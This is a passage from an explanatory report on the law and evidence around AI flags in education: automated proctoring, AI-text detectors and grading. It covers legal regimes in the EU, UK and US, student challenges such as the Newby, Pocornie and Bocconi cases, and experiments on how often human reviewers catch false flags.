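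There is a case for a stricter reading, because overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which they can hardly do if they never see it. Oversight must also aim to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. If proctoring software cancelled exams by itself and nobody looked at the results, the oversight would be hard to call effective, even if a technician could switch the software off. But this argument applies only to flags with consequences. If unread flags have none, a university could probably comply by checking a sample, monitoring error rates and reviewing any flag before acting on it.

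The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, may be more important in practice. It requires a school to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a proctoring company's instructions require an instructor to review each flag before reporting a student, that review becomes a legal duty for the university. Providers therefore have considerable influence over how much checking the law requires. A company could write strict instructions to protect itself, and the university would then need enough staff to follow them.

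Deployers must also monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. These logs could show which flags a person opened, if the software records that. Schools must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. But they don't have to tell a student about each flag, so a student may not know about a flag that nobody read.

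Article 27 also requires public institutions, and private ones that provide public services, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and how those affected can complain. A university that expected to review only a tenth of its flags would have to explain why that was enough.

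Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system in making a decision about them. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this right applies even when a person made the decision. People can also complain to the authority that enforces the Act, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

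These two rights don't cover every case. If a lecturer properly reviews an AI detector's score on a coursework essay before penalising the student, the decision isn't solely automated, so the GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't apply. The detector probably isn't high-risk, so Article 86 doesn't apply either. The student would have to rely on the university's own rules, national law and the GDPR's general rights.

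### Sensitive data for checking bias

To check whether its software flags disabled or Black students more often, a university needs data on disability or ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The 2026 amendment made such checks easier by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The permission also applies to schools that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, so it covers AI-text detectors and early warning systems.

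To use sensitive data to correct bias, the university must show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, wouldn't work. It must secure the sensitive data, limit who can see them, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. It can't transfer them to other parties or let other parties access them. Read literally, the last condition would stop a university from giving the data to the software company or an outside auditor, although either might be better able to do the analysis.

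Article 4a doesn't oblige universities to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will separately have to examine their data for it. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that providers and deployers of other systems can choose whether to do so, so a university may now test its essay detector for bias but doesn't have to.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was the lack of technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500 points out that the new date applies even if the others aren't ready.

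The amendment didn't postpone the right in Article 86. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so students probably can't use this right before then.

A high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union's amending law applies this test to each type and model of system, not to each copy. A company could therefore sell an old proctoring product to a new university in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as it hadn't significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This deadline should protect pupils at state schools, but students at a private university might have no such deadline. Ordinary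 software updates could bring some products under the rules earlier, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and allow most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

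The lecturer who gives an essay zero without reading it may therefore be acting lawfully in Britain, provided that the student finds out and can get a person to review the case. This protection comes after the decision and depends on the student asking for it. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the university generally needs the student's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

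The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could decide for many universities at once whether a quick look at a score is enough.

The Equality Act 2010 applies whether or not a person reviews an automated flag. Universities must make reasonable adjustments for disabled students and must not use practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. If proctoring software keeps flagging a student for movements caused by a disability, reviewing each flag may not be enough. The university may have to change the settings or offer another kind of exam.

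### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but the Constitution bars public institutions from taking away students' liberty or property without due process. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must tell students what they are accused of before suspending them for ten days or less. If they deny the accusation, the school must explain its evidence and hear their side. Longer suspensions and expulsions may require more formal procedures.

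Due process requires a person to listen to the student, but it doesn't require anyone to check the software. A school could describe the flag, hear the student's denial and still accept the flag. The courts also demand less when a decision is academic rather than disciplinary. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a medical school didn't need to hold a hearing before dismissing a student for poor clinical work. A student penalized for cheating would therefore usually get more protection than one given a low mark by an automated grader. Private universities aren't bound by these constitutional rules, so their students depend mainly on the university's handbook and contract law.

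The main student-records law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funds. Students, or the parents of younger pupils, can see education records within 45 days of asking. They can also request the correction of inaccurate or misleading information and get a hearing if the school refuses. A flag kept in a student's file is probably an education record, even if nobody has reviewed it. This could help a student whose old false flag comes up again in a later case, but only if the student knows to ask. Students can't use FERPA to dispute whether they deserved a grade. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court also held that individuals can't sue to enforce FERPA's privacy rules.

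Discrimination law applies to both flags and penalties. Federal law requires most schools and universities to make reasonable changes for disabled students, which would cover someone who needs a zoom function during an exam. Another federal law bars institutions that receive federal funding from discriminating by race or national origin. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can sue under that law only for intentional discrimination, which is difficult to prove when a program makes more errors for one group. Federal agencies could still act against such unequal effects, but a 2025 executive order made this a low priority.

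State laws fill some of the gaps. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces, which affects proctoring software that uses facial recognition. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that covered decisions about educational opportunities, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. A student's protection may depend on where they live, whether their university is public and what the software records.

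### What each regime demands for an unreviewed flag

| Regime | If nothing follows | If a penalty follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | General duties on accuracy, fairness and deletion | Forbidden if the effect is significant, unless an exception applies |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | For high-risk systems, trained overseers, monitoring and notice that the system is in use | The same, any review the provider's instructions require, and an explanation on request if the effect is significant |
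| United Kingdom | General data protection duties | Usually allowed if the student is told and can get human review |
| United States: public institutions | Access to the record on request | Notice and a chance to respond before suspension or expulsion |
| United States: private institutions | Access to the record on request, if federally funded | Mostly whatever the handbook or contract promises |

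## What has happened when students challenged a flag?

Students who win a challenge usually win because the institution handled their case unfairly. Courts and ombudsmen rarely decide whether the software was wrong. The published cases aren't representative, since most disputes end inside the institution and nobody reports the result.

### A score of 100 per cent

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay on Christianity and Islam. Turnitin's detector scored it as 100 per cent AI-generated, and his professor gave it zero. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with the essay. He denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which classed it as human-written.

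Several people at Adelphi handled the flag, but it isn't clear that any of them made an independent decision about it. The professor met with Newby and reported him to the university's academic integrity officer. Thirteen days later, the officer notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to look at the file and decide for themselves, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer refused within two days, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

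Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), came from the Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a trial court. New York courts intervene in a private university's disciplinary decision only if the decision had no rational basis or the university didn't substantially follow its own rules. The judge found that Adelphi had failed on both counts. The professor's email undermined the accusation, and the officer had ignored the results from the other detectors. The university had also not let Newby bring an adviser, although its conduct code promised him one. The judge also objected that the appeal went to the person who had made the original decision.

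The judge in Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi did not decide whether he had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector works, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used it. The parents' results don't settle whether he used AI either, because a score of 0 per cent is no easier to check than a score of 100. The conflicting scores did give the officer a reason to investigate further, and the judge faulted him for not considering them. A university that used the same detector but followed its own rules might well win a similar case.

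### Six complaints to an ombudsman

On 15 July 2025, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published summaries of six complaints about AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. Four of the complaints began with a detector flag. The OIA upheld two of these and partly upheld a third, and the university settled the fourth.

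In all four cases the university had considered more than the software's score. One complaint came from the autistic student whose earlier essay the same software had wrongly flagged. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel considered the student's written evidence, compared the new essay with some of their other work and gave it zero. The OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay. But the panel hadn't properly considered the student's plans and notes, and the university hadn't shared some of the evidence used in the comparison, so the student couldn't explain any differences. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

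Another university called an international student to a viva, an oral examination on the coursework, after Turnitin flagged it. The examiners decided from the answers that the student hadn't written the work. The student said they had submitted it long before the viva and had used Grammarly, a writing tool they believed was allowed because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university had shown the student none of its evidence before the viva and had asked about the subject but not how the student did the assignment. A viva like this tests what a student remembers and understands, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote the work.

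In the third case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA read the full transcript of the viva and found no such admission. The student had said that they used Google to find synonyms. The university had also not looked at notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to. HEPI emphasises that the university never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for someone writing in a second language. However, the student won only in part, because the OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion, based on another person having given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

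The university that settled had stronger evidence. A postgraduate's essay contained fake references, which language models are known to produce. The student blamed mistakes in recording many sources, and supplied the correct references and earlier drafts. The university may have had good reasons to disbelieve this explanation, but it hadn't written them down. After the OIA raised the problem, the university offered to reconsider the case.

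Students lost the other two complaints. According to the OIA, one student had told examiners in a viva that they had used AI to help write their dissertation, but hadn't made the university's required declaration on the submission form. The other, an MBA student, complained that the feedback on their dissertation was generic and that a detection tool had classed part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied using AI and explained that its markers worked from a set template, and the OIA rejected the complaint. If a detector flags a student's essay, the student could similarly argue that it follows a conventional structure.

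The OIA publishes these summaries for universities to learn from, so they don't show how often students win. About one in five complaints of all kinds was fully or partly upheld or settled, according to Advance HE's *Governance news alert*.

### A face the software could not find

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took online exams in 2020–21 with Proctorio, software that used the webcam to check that a student was present. It often failed to detect her, showed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times shut her out of an exam until she logged in again. She suspected it worked less well on dark skin. The university denied this, and she took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. The institute's decisions aren't binding and it can't award damages or impose fines, according to Erasmus Magazine's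 *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

The institute issued an interim decision in December 2022. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), which reprints the institute's press release, explains the reasoning. Pocornie had no effective way to examine how the software worked, so the institute let her rely on more general evidence. Research had found that face detection tends to perform worse on people with darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble. Together these facts created a presumption of discrimination, which the university then had to rebut.

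The university's first attempt to do so failed. It cited an external study that Proctorio had commissioned, but the study wasn't public and the institute couldn't examine it. The university also said its logs didn't show that Pocornie experienced exceptional difficulty compared with other students, but the data were incomplete and didn't compare her with others in enough detail. The institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

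In its final decision, on 17 October 2023, the institute found that the software had not discriminated against her. The university had shown that her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The institute also didn't blame the university for not testing the software for bias in advance, because the university had been under pressure during the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's assurances.

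The final decision doesn't contradict the interim one. Software can perform worse on dark skin on average and still fail for one dark-skinned student because of her internet connection. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, criticises the institute for considering Pocornie's case in isolation instead of examining whether the software discriminates in general. The group had reviewed the university's statistical evidence for Pocornie's advisers, an analysis written by one of the university's own professors, and argued that it didn't rule out discrimination. The criticism is fair with regard to other students, who learn little from the decision about whether the software is biased. But the institute also had to decide what had happened to Pocornie, and an average error rate couldn't settle that.

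She did win on how the university handled her complaint. The university took seven months to start dealing with it, and Ad Valvas reports that the institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. The university's statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (VU Amsterdam, 2023), apologises to her and promises a review of complaint handling, but the only fault it mentions is a lack of sufficient care.

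### Challenging the software instead of the flag

Students can also object to a system before it flags them. In September 2022 the distance-learning institute of the University of Paris 8 decided to run its online exams on a platform like TestWe, which includes proctoring. A student asked the administrative court in Montreuil to suspend the decision. Fifty other students and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, joined the case, and another 601 students signed a petition.

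TestWe's documentation indicated that the software could continuously analyse a student's face and gaze and access all the data on their computer. The university told the court that it would use only images taken at random moments, with human checks. But it couldn't explain what would technically prevent the software from collecting the rest, or specify which data it would collect and why. The Tribunal administratif de Montreuil therefore suspended the university's decision in its *Ordonnance du 14 décembre 2022* (2022), three weeks before the exams were due to start. La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithmic e-proctoring of exams* (2022) welcomes the result but rightly calls it a preliminary ruling, since the judges found serious doubt that the plan was lawful but did not make a final judgment against it.

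A judge rejected a similar challenge in Amsterdam, where student councils and a student tried to stop the University of Amsterdam from using Proctorio. According to the court records annotated by Eskens (2021), the university had adopted the software in May 2020, when its buildings were closed, and had limited its use to the pandemic and to exams for which it could find no suitable alternative. Paris 8 had a weaker case because by late 2022 it was able to offer exams in person and was doing so.

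Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further than either court. It fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 on 16 September 2021 after a student complained about Respondus, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The law firm Portolano Cavallo explains in *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing* that the university had processed students' biometric data and profiled them without a proper legal basis, and had given them vague information about transferring their data to the United States.

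The dispute continued in the courts. Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione, held in *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024) that software processes biometric data if it analyses footage of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and picks out anomalies. A proctoring company therefore can't avoid the strict rules on biometric data just by saying that its software looks for odd behaviour and doesn't identify anyone. A Milan court also ruled on the case in November 2025, and the Garante cites both judgments as confirming its decision.

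The Garante now advises universities they may record an exam, including students' faces, if they don't extract biometric data. But they may not use software that analyses body movements, mouse clicks or typing to produce risk scores or warnings of possible fraud, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Examination tests and distance learning courses, online Faq of the Privacy Guarantor*. On this view, a university can't make such flags lawful by promising that a person will review them. This is much stricter than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't ban proctoring software.

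Another Italian university, the online eCampus, used face recognition in 2024 to check attendance at teacher-training classes of 400 to 500 people. Students whom the software repeatedly failed to recognise could ask for a person to check their identity. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali still fined the university €50,000 in its *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026). No law authorised the face recognition, and the students' consent wasn't free because anyone who refused couldn't take the course. The university argued that students could have enrolled elsewhere, but the Garante rejected this.

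The university, eCampus, had kept photographs from failed checks until the final oral exam as evidence of absence. The Garante also reasoned that it had no need to keep them for so long, because a person could have looked at the student soon after the failed check.

### Who has to prove what

In its *Casework note*, the OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, so students don't have to prove their innocence. It also expects universities to give students all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, before any meeting. Under Adelphi's procedure, as the professor described it, a student was instead responsible by default.

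The burden of proof protects students less in AI cases than it might seem to. English and Welsh universities only need to find misconduct more likely than not, and a detector's percentage gives the student nothing specific to rebut. In practice, students have to show how they wrote the essay. In three of the four detector complaints to the OIA, either the student had supplied plans, notes or drafts, or the university had failed to ask for them. An honest student who wrote the essay in one evening and saved only the final version has much less evidence to offer.

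In proctoring disputes, the institution or the company usually holds the evidence. The Dutch institute's approach sensibly addresses this by letting a student use public research to raise a suspicion, then requiring the university to explain what happened. But this works only if the university has complete logs and can get information from the company. Good records can also help the institution. VU Amsterdam lost the interim round with incomplete data and won the final one after it could explain Pocornie's login problems.

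A student also needs someone who is free to disagree with the first decision. Adelphi's officer had little reason to overrule himself. The English or Welsh university that held the late viva rejected the student's appeal because "the grounds had not been met", without seriously considering the point about Grammarly. By contrast, the autistic student's university reversed its conclusion after the OIA pointed out what its panel had missed, even though the software's result had not changed.

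### Why few flags reach an outsider

It took 14 months from the accusation to clear Newby's record. Pocornie got a final decision more than two years after her exams, and the Bocconi case was still in court four years after the fine. The OIA is faster, taking 81 days on average to handle a complaint in 2025, but students reached it about three months after their university's final decision, according to the OIA's *Headlines of the year*. That adds up to nearly six months, on top of the university's internal procedures. Students must exhaust those first, according to Times Higher Education's *Financial crisis drives student complaints to record high* (2026). Even then, a student who wins may only get the university to reconsider the case.

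The Paris students succeeded in just a month, partly because they challenged the university's plan and didn't have to argue over what any one student had done. Their success also covered everyone due to sit the exams, whereas Newby's cleared only one student's record.

Going to court can also cost more than most families can afford. Newby's family said they had spent a six-figure sum on legal fees over a first-year essay. They had asked the judge to make Adelphi repay his tuition fees and related costs, but the order denied every request it didn't specifically address, including this one.

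Complaints about AI are still rare even where students have an ombudsman. The OIA reports that universities are handling more misconduct cases linked to AI. In *Sharing learning from complaints*, it describes the number of complaints about these cases for 2025 as small but growing. It suggests that one reason is that many universities respond to a first or minor offence with education instead of punishment, so students have less reason to complain.

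That policy is lenient towards students who did misuse AI, but it can leave a false finding on an innocent student's record. Adelphi treated Newby's case as "nondisciplinary", according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026), even though he received a zero and had to take a course on avoiding plagiarism. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, and CBS News reports that his parents hired a lawyer when they learned this.

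Students also have to know about a flag before they can challenge it. Newby, Pocornie and the students who went to the OIA over a detector flag found out through a zero, an accusation, a summons to a viva or an error message in the middle of an exam. Students get no such signal from an unread suspicion rating or a missed dropout warning.

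## When a person does check, how many wrong flags are caught?

In the most direct test available, trained exam proctors rejected between 50 and 71 per cent of false flags, depending on their instructions. The test covered one company and one kind of flag, but experiments with teachers and doctors also found that reviewers leave many errors uncorrected.

An institution's ordinary records show how often reviewers agree with the software, but not how many wrong flags they catch, because a reviewer may agree when the software is right or just defer to it. Duolingo, a language-learning company that also sells an online English exam, reports on its blog that about 90 per cent of its proctors agreed with its plagiarism detector, and credits such tools with making decisions more objective. But proctors who approved every flag without looking would have agreed 100 per cent of the time. A planted-error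 test avoids this problem by mixing known false flags into reviewers' ordinary work, so upholding one is certainly a mistake.

### Fake flags on clean exams

People take the Duolingo English Test at home, often to apply to a university. A proctor later watches the recording and decides whether the test taker followed the rules. One of the software's flags is for "copy-typing", typing out text from another source instead of composing it. A model measures how long the test taker holds each key and pauses between keys, since copying has a different rhythm from composing. The company estimates that the model wrongly flags about 1 per cent of honest test takers at the threshold chosen for the experiment.

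In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), who all work for Duolingo, tested what proctors do when a copy-typing flag is wrong. They randomly chose 170 exam sessions in which the model had raised no copy-typing flag, proctors had found no misconduct and nobody had asked for a second review. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't affect them. The researchers attached a fake copy-typing flag to each session and mixed the sessions into the normal workload without telling the proctors.

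Duolingo instructs its proctors to treat a flag as a preliminary alert and to look for evidence of cheating in the recording. In the first round, in early 2025, the proctors rejected only 50 per cent of the fake flags and upheld the rest, even though earlier proctors had found nothing wrong in the same sessions.

The guidelines at the time listed three signs of copy-typing: irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. Irregular typing is poor confirmation, because the model already uses typing to raise the flag. In March the company removed that sign and added the presence of an external resource. It also told proctors not to apply the flag if they saw no suspicious behaviour in the video. In July the researchers repeated the test with 170 different sessions, and proctors rejected 71 per cent of the fake flags. Both percentages come from a statistical model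 that allows for differences between proctors, so they describe a typical proctor and may differ slightly from the raw shares.

Proctors also became more sceptical of the software's real flags, rejecting 13 per cent of them under the new guidelines, up from 9 per cent. Belzak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which proctors clear more innocent people but dismiss more valid cases. But they acknowledge that nobody knows which of the real flags were correct.

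The figures also fit a more favourable explanation. Suppose 18 per cent of the real flags were wrong, and proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the fake ones and upheld all the correct flags. Rejections of real flags would then have risen from 9 to about 13 per cent without any cheat escaping. This is a best case, but it means the stricter guidelines may have let fewer cheats escape than it seems.

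The experiment's two rounds took place months apart and used different sessions, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the improvement. The experiment also had no comparison group of sessions that proctors re-examined without a flag, so it is hard to separate the flag's influence from ordinary disagreement between proctors. The fake flags were probably easier to reject than real false flags would be, because the researchers had excluded borderline sessions and the model had rated most of the remaining ones as very unlikely to involve copying. A real false flag marks someone whose typing resembles copying, and that person may also look more suspicious on video.

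Doctors did worse in a similar test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and that the doctors who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. They were about as likely to miss a factual error as an omission. Reviewing a medical message is a different task from watching an exam, but these reviewers were also experts in the subject and still missed most of the errors.

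### Which students get the benefit of the doubt

The proctors' catch rate depended heavily on the test taker's nationality. In the first round, they rejected 68 per cent of fake flags on Western (American, Canadian and French) test takers, 40 per cent on Indian test takers and only 18 per cent on Chinese test takers. Under the revised guidelines, the rates were 87 per cent for Western, 58 per cent for Indian and 71 per cent for Chinese test takers.

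The groups were small, with 25 Western, 15 Indian and 28 Chinese test takers in the first round and 30, 19 and 17 in the second. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the first-round gap between Chinese and Western test takers, or the later improvement for Chinese test takers. It could explain the smaller improvements for the other two groups. The paper's discussion describes the Western improvement as significant, but its results don't support this (p = 0.104).

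Belzak and colleagues conclude that the new guidelines reduced differences between nationalities without eliminating them. The gap between Western and Chinese test takers did shrink, from 50 percentage points to 16, but the gap between Western and Indian test takers was 28 points before the change and 29 after it.

One possible reason is that few proctors share a background with these test takers. About 70 per cent of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe and 13 per cent from Asia. An earlier study of the same exam, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), found that proctors were more likely to report rule violations by people of other nationalities than by people of similar ones. It also found tentative evidence that decisions based on AI signals were less prone to this bias than those based on human judgement alone. The planted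 flags show that a signal from software doesn't remove the problem. Every session in the sample had a fake flag, whatever the person's nationality, so the differences arose during human review.

### A wrong mark from an algorithm or a colleague

Marking allows a more controlled test, because an exercise can have a clearly correct mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to check one mark each. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own field, a list showing which of its five parts the student had got right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

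Some teachers saw a student who had four parts right and deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw a student who had one part right and deserved 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a human colleague or an algorithm. The exercise and the mark were otherwise the same, so any difference between the "human" and "algorithm" groups came from the label.

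Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the student deserved. The researchers measured the distance between that mark and the correct one, ignoring its direction:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and a teacher who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

When the mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points if teachers thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, locations and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. The unadjusted difference is about 14 per cent.

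When the mark was too generous, the average gap was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, which is not a significant difference. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, since the AI label could have increased the gap by as much as 0.4 points or reduced it by as much as 0.6. A separate analysis of all the teachers found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was harsh or generous.

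The label had a small effect compared with the error that teachers left under either label. Even with a list of the right and wrong answers, they left about half of a three-point error in place when the mark was too harsh, and about 60 per cent when it was too generous. Teachers may have been reluctant to lower a weak student's mark, whoever had given it. Harsh marks are closer to a false accusation of cheating, and most of the error that teachers left in them would have remained without any AI label.

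### Why distrust did not help

On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers' willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.0, and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.3. They also rated the supposed algorithm less favourably than the supposed colleague, yet they deferred to it more when its grading was harsh. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant".

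Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the algorithm seem competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent. The shares total more than 100 per cent because the two perceptions overlap. The paper also found that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their decision. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

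A simpler explanation is that an opinion about AI in general gives a teacher no reason to change a particular mark from 5 to 8. The teacher has to work out the correct mark first and then trust it more than the computer's. A teacher can dislike automated marking and still assume that the computer counted correctly.

The AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. The effect was small and could have been zero among teachers aged 51 or over, those without postgraduate degrees, science teachers and those less confident with technology. But the differences between these groups are too uncertain to justify choosing reviewers by age or subject, or assuming that a school's most enthusiastic users of technology will be its best checkers.

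The experiment made the correct mark unusually easy to find. Real marking is more ambiguous, and teachers do it under more time pressure, which could make them rely on AI more or prompt them to use their own judgement. No real student's mark depended on the result, and the teachers in the sample were older and more highly educated than Greek teachers as a whole.

In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that teachers need to learn when their own judgement is likely to fail, as well as being told that AI can be wrong. Her team is developing training for this. A larger trial could test how teachers respond to advice from an actual chatbot. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real student work shown under different names, with either no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or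 an assistant that gave consistently fair or consistently harsh advice. The trial was due to end in July 2026, but its registration contains no results.

### Why reviewers go along with the software

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong flag, as Duolingo's proctors did, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarises research on people, which found that explanations of an AI's output can make them rely on it too much. Explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. So a note of when a student's face left the frame should help an instructor, while highlighted sentences in an AI-text detector's report may only make a score the instructor can't check more persuasive.

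The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when they had a more favourable attitude to AI, or when a correction took extra work. A misconduct system can easily create the same problem, for example if an instructor can uphold a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it.

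How often reviewers find what they are looking for also affects their judgment. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people say "no" more often and miss more of the real cases when something is rare. If most proctoring flags are false alarms, an instructor gets used to dismissing them and may dismiss the recording that shows real cheating. When most flags are correct, a reviewer may uphold a false one out of habit. Duolingo's proctors upheld about nine in ten real flags, so they had reason to expect that the next one would be right too.

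Adding reviewers may not solve this. People who see the same mix of cases tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion is less independent than it looks. An institution could try planting more of the rare cases and telling reviewers afterwards whether they judged them correctly.

Reviewers can also trust software too little. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which human fact-checkers saw an AI system's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the system's confidence was very high, the fact-checkers did worse than the system would have done alone. More suspicion therefore doesn't always make review more accurate. A reviewer who rejected every flag would catch every false one but would also clear every flagged student who had cheated.

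### Overseers who marked everything again

Some reviewers do the opposite and redo the software's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with marking experience in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI grading system. Each had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark. They later called this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant said the layout looked so much like ordinary marking that they fell back on old habits.

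Participants then suggested checking a smaller number of answers, such as unusual answers, answers with zero or full marks, and answers the AI had marked with low confidence. One participant looked for students who might fail because the AI had marked them too strictly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another focused on answers with full marks, so could only lower marks, and felt bad about it. Some participants considered choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would be more pleasant but a poor way to find errors.

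The participants' designs for a better system reflected these experiences. Some participants left out the "accept" button because having to approve each answer encouraged them to mark it again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups wanted ways to sort or group the answers so that overseers could start with the important ones.

These ideas suit overseeing thousands of routine marks better than reviewing accusations. If a flag could lead to a misconduct case, someone should have to record a decision on it, even if that slows the work. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants found, so it is unclear whether the designs would help people catch more errors or only make the work more pleasant.

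People can become discouraged even when they aren't expected to check everything. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that answered questions for a statistics course but didn't mark work. Students had 2,493 interactions with it, and the tutors chose some to read and commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. They liked the filters for choosing conversations and the discussion page that the researchers added, but their doubts about their impact remained.

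The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error, and one noticed having judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues argue that a better interface can't fix this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. Duolingo's experience supports their argument. Its proctors rejected many more fake flags after the company changed the written standard, although proctors still judged the recordings.

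### What happens to 1,000 false flags

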